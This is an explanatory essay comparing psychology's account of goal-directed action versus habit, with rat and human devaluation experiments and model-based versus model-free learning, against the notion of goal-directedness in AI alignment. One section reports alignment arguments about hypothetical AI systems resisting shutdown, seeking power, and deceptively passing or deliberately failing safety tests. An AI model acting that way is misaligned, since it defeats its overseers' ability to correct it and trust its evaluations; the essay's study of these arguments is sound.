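# Goal-directed behaviour in psychology and goal-directedness in AI alignment: do they match?

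## What the two fields call goal-directed

Goal-directedness is the property of acting in pursuit of an end, but psychology and AI alignment apply the term to different things. Psychologists who study learning apply it to single actions. An animal's action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because of what the action causes and because the animal currently values that result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, apply the term to whole systems. They call a system goal-directed if its behaviour or inner workings are those of something pursuing an end across changing circumstances. Psychologists have more than forty years of experiments behind their notion. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues,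 2026) reports that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Psychologists' tests could be useful in alignment research if the two notions match, but a passed test could mislead if they don't.

Two tic-tac-toe programs, which Rohin Shah (2018) asks the reader to imagine in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, illustrate the intuition that both fields are trying to capture. The first chooses its moves by minimax, a search procedure for two-player games. It lists every way the game could continue to its end and scores each final board, say +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works back from those scores to the current position, taking the highest score where the turn is its own and the lowest where the turn is the opponent's, and plays the move with the best score. The second program looks up its move in a table that has a move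 for every position. The table need not be large, since Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, found that 22 entries are enough for a program that never loses.

The two programs play identically, but only the minimax player seems to be trying to win. According to Shah, the difference lies in how they respond if the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player reverses its scores for the final boards and plays the new game perfectly. The table player keeps making its old moves, many of which complete rows, so it loses to almost anyone.

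Not everyone shares this intuition. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that a goal was at work when somebody made the table. Shah agreed that some goal or specification had picked out the moves, but replied that it need not be inside the system. *Three levels of motivation* describes a similar player, Tiffany, whose maker worked through every game and hard-coded a response to each situation. The essay holds that if Tiffany plays well enough, "optimising for tic-tac-toe performance" is still the best description of her. Shah could accept that description as a way to predict her play in ordinary games. The disagreement is over whether it must also predict her play after the rules change.

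### Goal-directed actions and habits

The standard psychological definition comes from the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In his 2016 formulation, quoted in the lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, an action is goal-directed if two representations interact to produce it. One represents "the causal relationship between the action and outcome", and the other represents the outcome's current value to the animal. They must combine "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". Perez and Dickinson (2019) call these representations a belief and a desire in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. They write that learning brings the animal's representations into line with what its actions actually cause, while acting brings the world into line with what the animal wants.

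The opposite of a goal-directed action is a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers. Suppose someone sees a friend's empty glass and pours. They may pour because they want the glass full and believe that pouring will fill it, which makes the action goal-directed. Or they may pour out of habit, because pouring at the sight of an empty glass has brought rewards in the past, and each reward strengthened the connection between the sight and the movement until the sight alone was enough to trigger it. An observer may see no difference between the two. But the strength of a habit depends only on what the action brought about before and how rewarding that was then, not on what the person now wants or believes the action will do.

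Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, turn this into a working criterion, under which an action is goal-directed if it responds both to changes in its causal relationship to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Shah's reversed rule changes the value, since the same marks still make a row but having one is no longer desirable. Psychologists make a similar change in outcome devaluation, where they make a food worthless after training and watch whether the animal still works for it.

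So the minimax player also counts as goal-directed by psychological standards. The table player is harder to classify. It behaves as if by habit, but a habit in Dickinson's sense is learned through reward, and a programmer could simply have typed in the table. Psychology also has an unresolved question that resembles the dispute about the table's maker. According to the lecture notes, a habitual action is still directed to an outcome, since the habit exists because such actions brought about that outcome in the past. An action can therefore be directed to an outcome because of its history, even if nothing in the animal represents that outcome at the time.

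Dickinson's definition applies to actions rather than animals. The same rat can press the same lever as a goal-directed action early in training and as a habit after long practice. Perez and Dickinson built their model to reproduce this transition. Under this definition, the question of whether a rat is goal-directed is incomplete without the action and the stage of training.

### Policy, reward, utility function, world model

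Alignment researchers describe systems in terms taken from machine learning and decision theory. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. Arghal and colleagues write it π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. The table is a policy written out entry by entry. The minimax player has the same policy in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but it computes each entry when it needs it.

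To do so it uses a *world model*, an internal representation of which situations follow from which actions. In tic-tac-toe the rules of the game are all the world model a player needs. It also uses a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how strongly the agent prefers each; the scores +1, 0 and −1 are a very small utility function. Where the results of an action are uncertain, decision theorists weight the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and add up:

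EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

*Reward* is a number that a system receives after it acts during training. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), standard models in this tradition assume that every goal can be expressed as maximising a suitably designed reward. Reward, though easily confused with utility, is part of the training process. The finished system may not contain anything like a utility function. If it does, that function may not resemble the reward, and much of the worry about trained systems comes from this possibility.

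Dickinson's definition uses concepts similar to these. The lecture notes roughly match belief in philosophy with a representation of the causal relationship in animal learning and subjective probability in decision theory. They match desire with incentive value and preference, respectively. In the formula above, P(o | a) would be the belief and U(o) the desire. Several alignment theorists considered defining a goal-directed agent as a system that maximises expected utility, but found that this definition fails.

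### Five properties of a goal-directed agent

The reason for the failure appears in a literature review that Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published in January 2021. They read what alignment researchers and some philosophers and psychologists had written about goal-directedness, and extracted five properties for checking any proposed definition. They did not claim that a goal-directed system must have all five, and they treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

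They start from the premise that the space of possible goals has to be restricted. Shah had argued that if any utility function can count as a goal, then everything has one, because any behaviour maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to all other histories. The table player would then have a goal, and so would a twitch. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A", and he admits that he has no theory that separates them. Others the reviewers cite would allow only simple utility functions, or would express goals in the system's own concepts.

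A second property is explainability. Describing a system by its goal should explain and predict its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does, and this advantage should be larger the more goal-directed the system is. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, someone who knows that the Go program AlphaGo is playing to win can predict with some confidence how the game will end, even if they can't predict its next move.

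The next idea is generalisation, which the tic-tac-toe pair illustrates. A system striving for something adjusts when its environment changes. This is central to Shah's proposal that a goal-directed agent has some goal such that one can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. The reviewers found nobody who denied that a goal-directed system generalises, given some competence. In discussing generalisation, they also cite the psychological contrast between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so alignment researchers had themselves noticed the resemblance.

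The fourth property, far-sightedness, has much less of a counterpart in psychology. Nearly every alignment source in the review includes concern with the long-term consequences of actions in goal-directedness. Cognitive neuroscientists do not, and they consider an animal that acts for something expected in the next second just as goal-directed as any other.

The last property is a link with competence. The reviewers distinguish a system's ultimate ability to achieve its goal from how efficiently it moves towards that goal. Ultimate ability matters little beyond a bare minimum, since a weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one and merely has worse beliefs about how. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness. The two are difficult to separate in practice. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) object that the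 AI safety literature has often taken goal-directedness to be a propensity to achieve a goal, which mixes it up with capability. They ask instead whether a model uses the capabilities it has.

### Why alignment theorists care

Shah wanted a definition that would help him understand the risk from AI. Commenting on a draft of the review, he doubted that an account of what people ordinarily mean by goals would reveal much about that risk. He had in mind what he calls the Misspecified Goal Argument. The argument is that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals. If the goals are even slightly wrong, the best plan for achieving them may be very bad for people, and the system will work against anyone who tries to interfere. The standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which resists being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

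That is a prediction about a new situation, and it assumes that the agent's behaviour there will follow from its goal. A coffee-fetching lookup table with no entry for a hand on the off switch would do nothing about it. Arguments about power-seeking depend on the same assumption. Money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any large aim, so a system that plans far enough ahead towards such an aim has a reason to acquire them. Shah treats this as a consequence of goal-directedness, not part of its definition. Arguments about deception also assume a goal-directed agent. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals.

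Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks that most discourse about AI alignment depends in some way on the assumption of goal-directedness. He distinguishes a "clean" version, in which a system's cognition divides into a goal and an engine for pursuing it, from a "messy" version, in which goals, sub-goals, beliefs and capabilities are tangled together. He says he is not fully clear on the distinction himself. A researcher quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) was blunter: "we don't really understand the phenomenon that well".

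Shah doubts that calling a system goal-directed always justifies predictions about extreme scenarios, such as a struggle over the off switch. Such predictions make sense only if the system's pursuit of a goal really does predict what it will do in new situations. People may instead call it goal-directed because they know too little about it to have a better model. A commenter on his post avoided this doubt by starting from people, arguing that some people pursue goals, that they will be tempted to build machines that pursue those goals better than they can, and that their rivals will have to build such machines too. Shah thought this a good argument but added that it leaves room for solutions other than giving an agent the right goal.

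### What a match would be

That the two notions match could mean that the same systems qualify under both. Since psychologists classify actions and alignment theorists classify agents, a system would then be a goal-directed agent exactly when its actions, or enough of them, are goal-directed. One system that clearly qualifies under one notion but not the other would refute this claim.

A weaker claim is that every goal-directed agent in the alignment sense performs goal-directed actions in the psychologists' sense, though something can perform such actions without being such an agent. Perhaps a rat that presses a lever for an immediate food pellet is an example, since its action is goal-directed but it is not much of an agent in the alignment sense. If this claim is right, a system that failed the psychologists' tests for reasons other than confusion or incompetence would not be a goal-directed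 agent, but a system that passed could still be harmless.

The same mechanism could also underlie both. The title of a February 2020 post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, suggests a candidate, which is choosing actions by means of a world model. But two programs can get the same verdict from a test of goal-directedness while using different mechanisms. If the table player had a second table for the reversed game and a switch to select between them, it would adapt to Shah's new rule as well as the minimax player does, with no search at all. Telling the two programs apart would then require a third game or a look inside them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) questions the assumptions behind both the behavioural and the mechanistic way of looking for goals.

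Each later section tests one component of the comparison, beginning with the experiments by which psychologists tell a goal-directed action from a habit.

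## How psychologists tell a goal-directed action from a habit

When a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, watching it press doesn't show whether it is acting to get the food or out of habit. In either case, we would expect it to keep pressing for as long as it is hungry and the food keeps coming.

*The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, explains how an experimenter can tell a goal-directed action from a habit. If the food loses its value after training, the rat's preference changes but the strength of any habit does not. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing as much as before.

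### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tried this in two experiments. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In the first experiment the rats got the two foods on different days, and in the second the foods alternated within every session.

Next, the rats learned to dislike one of the foods. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimental group learned to dislike the food that the lever had produced, and the control group learned to dislike the free food. All the rats then returned to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing produced nothing. In both experiments the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than those that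 disliked the free food.

Psychologists run this test in extinction, when the lever no longer produces food, so that the rat can't learn from eating the food during the test. If pellets still came, a rat with a pure habit would press without expecting a pellet, eat one that now disgusted it, and press less from then on. A rat that presses less in extinction must have learned on one occasion that the lever produces this food, learned on another that the food is now unpleasant, and combined the two.

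The free food deals with a different worry. Illness might make a rat sluggish or put it off food in general, and it would then press less whatever it knew about the lever. But the control rats had also acquired an aversion, to the free food they had eaten over the same period of training. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked, so the rats must have learned which food it produced. Adams and Dickinson also had to show that the aversions were equally strong in both groups, because a weaker aversion could have made the control rats press more. In a later test, in which the rats could earn food again, the two aversions were comparable in strength.

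Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the pressing seemed to be "controlled by knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal". But the rats that disliked their food did not stop pressing altogether. He later wrote that he and Adams had suspected the remaining pressing was habitual, because the food's current value seemed not to affect it.

*The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* takes its title from this result. If pressing is a habit, devaluation should not affect it at all, and if it is goal-directed, devaluation should stop it. The proposed solution is that "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes, and that both kinds of process can contribute to one action. Alternatively, some presses may be goal-directed and others habitual. A devaluation test therefore measures the difference between two rates of pressing. Psychologists who call the pressing goal-directed based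 on this difference mean that it is reliably greater than zero, and habit may still contribute a good deal to the pressing.

### What long practice does

The same procedure can give a different result after long training. Adams (1982) found that rats with enough practice kept pressing a lever for a food that had lost its value. Psychologists usually explain this as a habit that strengthens until it controls the behaviour. Long training is also the usual laboratory model of how habits form in people.

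Not all experiments have produced this finding. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams in support of the claim that training produces habits and Colwill and Triola (2002) against it. The result seems to depend largely on how many actions the animal learns. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that habits do not emerge when animals learn more than one action, each with its own outcome.

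Dickinson had suggested in 1985 that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and not because of the amount of training in itself. An overtrained rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it seldom finds out what happens when it doesn't press. A rat with two actions to choose from always leaves one of them undone, so it keeps learning what difference each one makes.

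The schedule of reward has a similar effect. On a ratio schedule, the rat earns a pellet for a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster earns hardly anything extra. Watson and colleagues report that interval schedules make behaviour insensitive to devaluation sooner than ratio schedules do. They also describe an experiment in which Gremel and Costa (2013) combined the two schedules to train mice to press the same lever for the same pellet as a goal-directed action in one context and as a habit in another.

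Klossek and colleagues (2011) found a comparable result in people, who performed actions to see video clips. Some participants trained with a choice of two actions and others with one action at a time, and the experimenters matched how often each group performed each action. They then showed the participants one of the clips until they tired of it. Those who had trained with a choice then preferred the action that produced the other clip, while those who had trained on single actions chose both equally often.

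If Dickinson is right, long practice can undermine the animal's knowledge of what its action causes, leaving only the habit. On another view, the belief stays intact but a growing habit overpowers it. An overtrained rat has also eaten far more pellets while hungry, and in some experiments that experience, rather than the extra pressing, made its behaviour resistant to a change in its hunger.

### Contingency degradation

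Devaluation changes what the food is worth. Contingency degradation leaves its worth alone and changes what the action achieves. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of this, a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(r | a) − P(r | not a)

Here P(r | a) is the probability of the reward if the animal performs the action, and P(r | not a) is the probability if it does not. Suppose a press has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pellet and no pellet ever comes without a press, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that each second without a press also has a 5 per cent chance of bringing one. Food follows a press as often as before, and the food is just as good, but ΔP is now zero, so a rat that wants food has no reason to press. A habit should persist, because food still follows the press and keeps strengthening the habit.

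A decline in pressing could have duller causes, since free food fills the rat up and takes time to eat. An experimenter can check for this by teaching the rat two actions for two foods and giving away only one of the foods. General fullness and time spent eating should then reduce both actions, whereas knowledge of what each action achieves should reduce only one. (The rat might still tire of the particular food that it gets for nothing.)

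Unlike a devaluation test, this one can't take place in extinction, because the animal has to experience the new arrangement to learn that its action no longer matters. If it keeps pressing, it may have a habit, or it may not have noticed the change.

### Belief, desire and the taste of the food

Heyes and Dickinson (1990) argued that psychologists can justifiably explain some animal actions by beliefs and desires, and Dickinson and Balleine (1994) developed this account for goal-directed action. Their belief and desire criteria correspond to the two representations in Dickinson's definition, of what the action causes and of what the outcome is now worth. Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire.

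Devaluation and contingency degradation overlap in what they test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in an outcome's value can affect an action directly only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and uses the current value in deciding what to do. A rat that passes a devaluation test in extinction must therefore know something about what its action produces. Contingency degradation also tests whether the rat keeps track of what would happen if it did nothing.

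Correctly answering a question about what an action causes is not enough to satisfy the belief criterion, which requires that the belief control the action. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Vaghi and colleagues of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients had intact explicit knowledge of what their actions did, but they responded more often than healthy people when an action had only a weak effect on the outcome.

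The desire criterion raises the question of how illness leads a rat to value a food such as sucrose less. Balleine and Dickinson proposed that the illness leaves only a latent association, and that the rat discovers sucrose is now unpleasant when it next tastes some and is disgusted. They called this discovery incentive learning. Another possibility is that sucrose, once followed by illness, becomes a signal for illness, and the rat avoids it from then on.

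Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount an experiment that distinguished between the two proposals. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then had one injection of lithium chloride. In the next extinction test, only the rats that had tasted sucrose again since the injection pressed less. If the sucrose had become a signal for illness, all of them should have pressed less, whether or not they had tasted it again. Balleine (1992) found something similar with hunger. Rats that had learned to press while full pressed more when hungry only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry.

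Rescorla (1992, 1994) then obtained a contrary result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was paired with illness a single time, the rats performed the action for that food less, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues traced the difference to the equipment. In the earlier experiments the rats had to push a panel to reach the food, and they pushed it less at once even when they did not press the lever less. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so the press or pull was the last thing his rats did before reaching the food.

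To see whether closeness to the food made the difference, they taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats received lithium chloride immediately. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In an extinction test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the delayed group did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

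Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action close to the food is subject to a Pavlovian process, which depends on what the animal associates with the food and not on what it knows about its own action. Only the more distant action depends on the value the animal has learned by tasting. The first experiment had eight rats per group, so the evidence isn't overwhelming, but it suggests that a devaluation test can mislead in both directions. A rat may keep pulling the chain because it hasn't yet learned that sucrose is nasty, in which case the pulling needn't be a habit. It may also press the lever less for reasons that have little to do with whether it wants the outcome.

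If incentive learning is necessary, a rat's equivalent of U(o) is a stored value that the rat revises through experience, so it can meet the desire criterion and still fail to act on what would now be good for it. By contrast, reversing the minimax tic-tac-toe player's scores for the final boards changes its very next move.

### Separate systems in the rat brain

Brain damage can remove one kind of control and spare the other. Much of this work concerns the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Watson and colleagues report that rats respond habitually if its medial part stops working. If the lateral part stops working, behaviour that had been habitual comes back under goal-directed control. Other experimenters found a similar division of roles between the prelimbic and infralimbic regions of the prefrontal cortex, and between two parts of the amygdala.

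Damaging the lateral striatum restored goal-directed control, which would be odd if a habit were only the absence of that control. The lateral striatum must have been contributing something that kept the rat responding regardless of the food's value.

Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which other lesions, to hippocampal structures or to particular connections, made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. They suggest that the two tests engage the habit system through different learning mechanisms. A rat with this damage may know that pressing brings food and want the food, but fail to register that the food would have come without pressing. Whether its pressing counts as goal-directed depends on which test the experimenter uses. Watson and colleagues observe that most habit research uses only devaluation.

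### Attempts to create habits in people

The rat experiments suggest that, with enough practice, people's goal-directed actions should also become habits. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to confirm this. Their participants practised pressing keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

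This was still the only published demonstration of its kind in people when de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the same effect.

| Experiment | What participants worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | avoiding an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| 1B | avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
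| 2 | pictures of coins, worth points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| 3A | M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| 3B | M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In Experiment 1A, a square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and pressing the pedal on that side prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participant that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the wrist that could still be shocked. Extra training made no significant difference. In the version with noise, responses to the harmless warning fell by 79 per cent. The effect of training was close to statistically significant in that version, but the people with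 the most practice did not differ from those with the least.

Experiment 2 used time pressure to provoke slips. Participants learned which key earned which coin, heard that a stock market crash had made some coins costly to collect, and then saw the old cues in rapid succession. They avoided the costly coins equally well whether they had practised the response 32 or 160 times.

Experiments 3A and 3B, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi's procedure but without the scanner. Participants with three days of training pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, as did those with one day. In both experiments, the data were nearly four times more likely if the extra training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation than if it had an effect.

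De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that people went on responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, and that this could well be habit. But the experimenters couldn't increase it by adding practice. They mention one diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254, so three days may be too few. The stress and noise of Tricomi's scanner may also have made people more likely to act out of habit. However, Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment inside a scanner and again found no effect of longer training.

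The remaining possibility was that devaluation was the wrong test for people, so Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation. In their first experiment, 50 students responded to shapes on a screen for coins over three days. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in 6. During training, each second with a response had a 60 per cent chance of paying out, and seconds without a response never paid out. In the test, the chance stayed at 60 per cent for responding but rose to 90 per cent for doing nothing. This is harsher than the version described for rats, because responding now reduced participants' earnings.

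Before the test, the students responded in about 90 per cent of the available seconds to the heavily practised shape and 88 per cent to the other. In the test, these figures fell to 38 and 36 per cent. The data were about seven times more likely if practice made no difference than if it did, and practice had no detectable effect in two further experiments either. Individuals differed widely, though, in how much they responded and in how well they judged that the arrangement had changed.

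### Does persistence show a habit?

The failures drew attention to a weakness in the definition. In these tests, experimenters infer a habit only from a lack of change in behaviour, which can have many other causes. Watson and colleagues list several. The subject may be confused, may not have learned what the action does, or may be exploring because the usual rewards have stopped. The experiment may include too few animals to detect a real difference. Responding also declines during an extinction test, so averaging over a longer period may hide a difference that is clear in the first minutes.

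De Wit and colleagues add that persistence could reflect either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Psychiatric researchers have often taken persistence in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder as a sign of excessive habit. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that healthy people form similar habits but are better able to override them. In two studies they cite, sensitivity to devaluation was associated with more planning ahead (model-based control, in reinforcement learning terms) but not with model-free learning, which many theorists identify with habit.

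Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated Tricomi's experiment at several laboratories, and their planned analysis again found no effect of longer training. In a second, unplanned analysis, they sorted participants by how much their behaviour had changed. About two thirds had responded almost equally for the food they were tired of and the food they still wanted, but the remaining third had changed enough to make the whole sample look goal-directed on average. Pool and colleagues proposed that most people had already formed a habit after one day of training, so two more days could add little.

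Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that these people had no habit. Someone who is full of popcorn may still want to earn some for later, or may press because pressing is less boring than sitting still. Such a person is pursuing a goal, but not the one the experimenter has in mind. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also find it implausible that habits reach full strength in a day, because people who formed habits that quickly would be stuck with rigid responses when their situation soon changed.

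The researchers reran the experiment with 107 students, replacing the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money. After training, they announced that one of the two would now cost participants money. This time, 71 of the 107 fell into the group that clearly adjusted. The proportion was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if habits grew with training. The participants who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant than the others did. When the researchers reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data, they again found that people whose liking for the food had dropped less were less likely to change their behaviour.

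This is a serious objection to Pool's interpretation, but it is not conclusive. Liking and behaviour were modestly correlated (0.20 in Pool's data, 0.28 in Gera's and 0.32 in the new experiment), so failed devaluation can account for only part of the persistence. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted a single goal-directed group and found two. An explicit announcement about money may prompt people to think about what they are doing, a concern de Wit and colleagues raised about their own coin experiment. If they are right, the new procedure could have suppressed habits that people had formed.

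Defenders of habit research put more weight on this last point. Watson and colleagues argue that a noticeable change between training and test can quickly restore goal-directed control, and that being full may itself be such a change. If so, a person who passes the test may still have a strong habit that the test did not detect. They also cite the lesion studies, which support a separate habit system regardless of how the human experiments turn out. They concede that behaviour in these tests is better described as a matter of degree, and recommend measuring how sensitive each individual is at different stages of the test.

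Some recent experiments test for positive signs of habit instead. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) attributes the earlier failures to laboratory training, which is short, concentrated and done in an unfamiliar setting. Training people through an app did produce habits, which increased with the length of training. In the experiments reported in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Overtrained participants were more biased towards the more practised responses than moderately trained ones when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they answered after two and a half to three seconds.

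This is better evidence of habit than persistence alone, because the bias grows with practice and pushes people towards a particular response. Confusion or generally weak control would not obviously produce such a bias, and probably would not disappear two seconds later. The same person can therefore look habitual or goal-directed in the same task, depending on how long they take to answer.

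## Planning with a model and acting on stored values

A rat that presses less for a food it has learned to dislike must combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. The devaluation experiments show that rats can do this, but not how, or why long practice can stop them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed an explanation from reinforcement learning. They identified goal-directed action with model-based control, in which the animal works out the consequences of its actions from a world model, and habit with model-free control, in which it relies on values stored from past reward. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes this pairing as the prevailing theory.

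### Two ways to value a lever press

Suppose that pressing a lever produces a pellet with probability 0.8, that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat, and that the effort of pressing costs 1. Doing nothing costs nothing and earns nothing. A model-based system computes the value of pressing, Q(press), when it needs it, by adding up the possible outcomes *o*:

Q(press) = Σₒ P(o | press) × U(o) − cost = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7

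This is the formula for expected utility with the cost of pressing taken off.

A model-free system keeps only the number Q(press), with no record of what pressing produced. After each press it compares the reward *r* with the stored value and moves the stored value part of the way towards it:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α × [r − Q(press)]

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and α, the *learning rate*, sets how far the value moves. A press that brings a pellet is worth 9, after subtracting 1 for the press itself, and a press that brings nothing is worth −1. If the stored value starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first pellet raises it to 0.9 and the second to 1.71. It stops climbing at around 7, where a pellet adds 0.2 and a missing pellet subtracts 0.8. Pellets come four times as often as they fail to, so these changes cancel out on average.

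Both systems now value pressing at 7, so we could not tell from the rat's behaviour which one it is using. Then the rat eats some pellets away from the lever, falls ill, and learns that they are worth nothing. The model-based system changes the value of the pellets from 10 to 0 and calculates that pressing is worth −1, which is worse than doing nothing, so a rat using this system stops pressing. The stored value is still 7, because only pressing can change it and the rat has not pressed since falling ill.

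In the extinction test that follows, each press takes effort and brings no food, so the stored value falls to 6.2, then 5.48, and drops below zero after 20 presses. It would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked pellets. Evidence of planning therefore comes from a difference in pressing between the two rats, not from a decline during the test.

Contingency degradation separates the two systems less clearly. If pellets also arrive with probability 0.8 when the rat does nothing, then doing nothing is worth 8 and pressing is still worth 7. A planner that has noticed the change stops pressing. But a model-free system that also stores a value for doing nothing will eventually stop too, if the rat pauses often enough to learn that value. With the same learning rate, the value rises from 0 to above 7 after about 20 periods of waiting. This test can't take place in extinction, so the stored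 values have time to update.

Most tasks have more than one step. The rat presses the lever, for example, and then has to put its head into a food tray. For such sequences, Daw and colleagues define the value of an action *a* in a situation *s* by the situations *s′* that may follow:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The value at the end of the sequence is the value of the outcome. A model-based system applies the formula by following each branch to its end, as the minimax player does in tic-tac-toe, though without an opponent. A model-free system instead updates the value of one situation from the stored value of the next, so as the rat repeats the sequence, value spreads backwards from the food to the tray and from the tray to the lever.

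Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that the two systems therefore differ in kind, not in how fast they learn. A planner that has learned about a change anywhere in the sequence can choose correctly at the lever on its first attempt. A system with stored values generally has to go from the lever to the changed outcome before it can do so. Neuroscientists took the model-free account seriously partly because the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles the prediction error.

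### Which system takes control

Daw and colleagues assumed that the brain runs both systems side by side, and proposed that the more certain one decides when they disagree. In their model, each system keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of an action, and the animal acts on the value from the system whose distribution has the smaller variance. Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value, not randomness in its outcome. If a lever delivers a reward at random half the time, an animal that knows this probability can be certain of the lever's value.

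Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. If it learns something new about the tray, it can revise the value of every action that leads there, whereas stored values change only as the actions are repeated. Both systems' estimates become more certain with practice, but never completely certain, because in Daw and colleagues' model the task may change and old experience gradually stops being relevant. The planner also has to take shortcuts, because a full search takes too long in realistic tasks. Daw and colleagues assume that the resulting errors add up with each step.

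In the simulations, the stored value eventually took control of the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the planner kept control of the tray entry, which is one step away. This matches the effect of long training on rats' lever pressing, and there was some evidence that their tray entries stayed sensitive to devaluation throughout. When the task had two actions for two foods, the same amount of experience had to cover more possibilities, and the planner kept control of the distant action too. The snack experiments with people also used two foods, so the model gives some reason to expect that three days of practice would not produce habits there.

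The match is only qualitative, as Daw and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the noise they added to the search. They also had little evidence of where or how the brain compares the two uncertainties. But the model does make a testable prediction about incentive learning, in which a rat works less for a devalued food only after tasting it again. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner already has the food's new value, and that tasting the food makes this estimate certain enough to override the stored value. If so, rats with a damaged habit system should work less for the food without tasting it again, because there would be no stored value to override.

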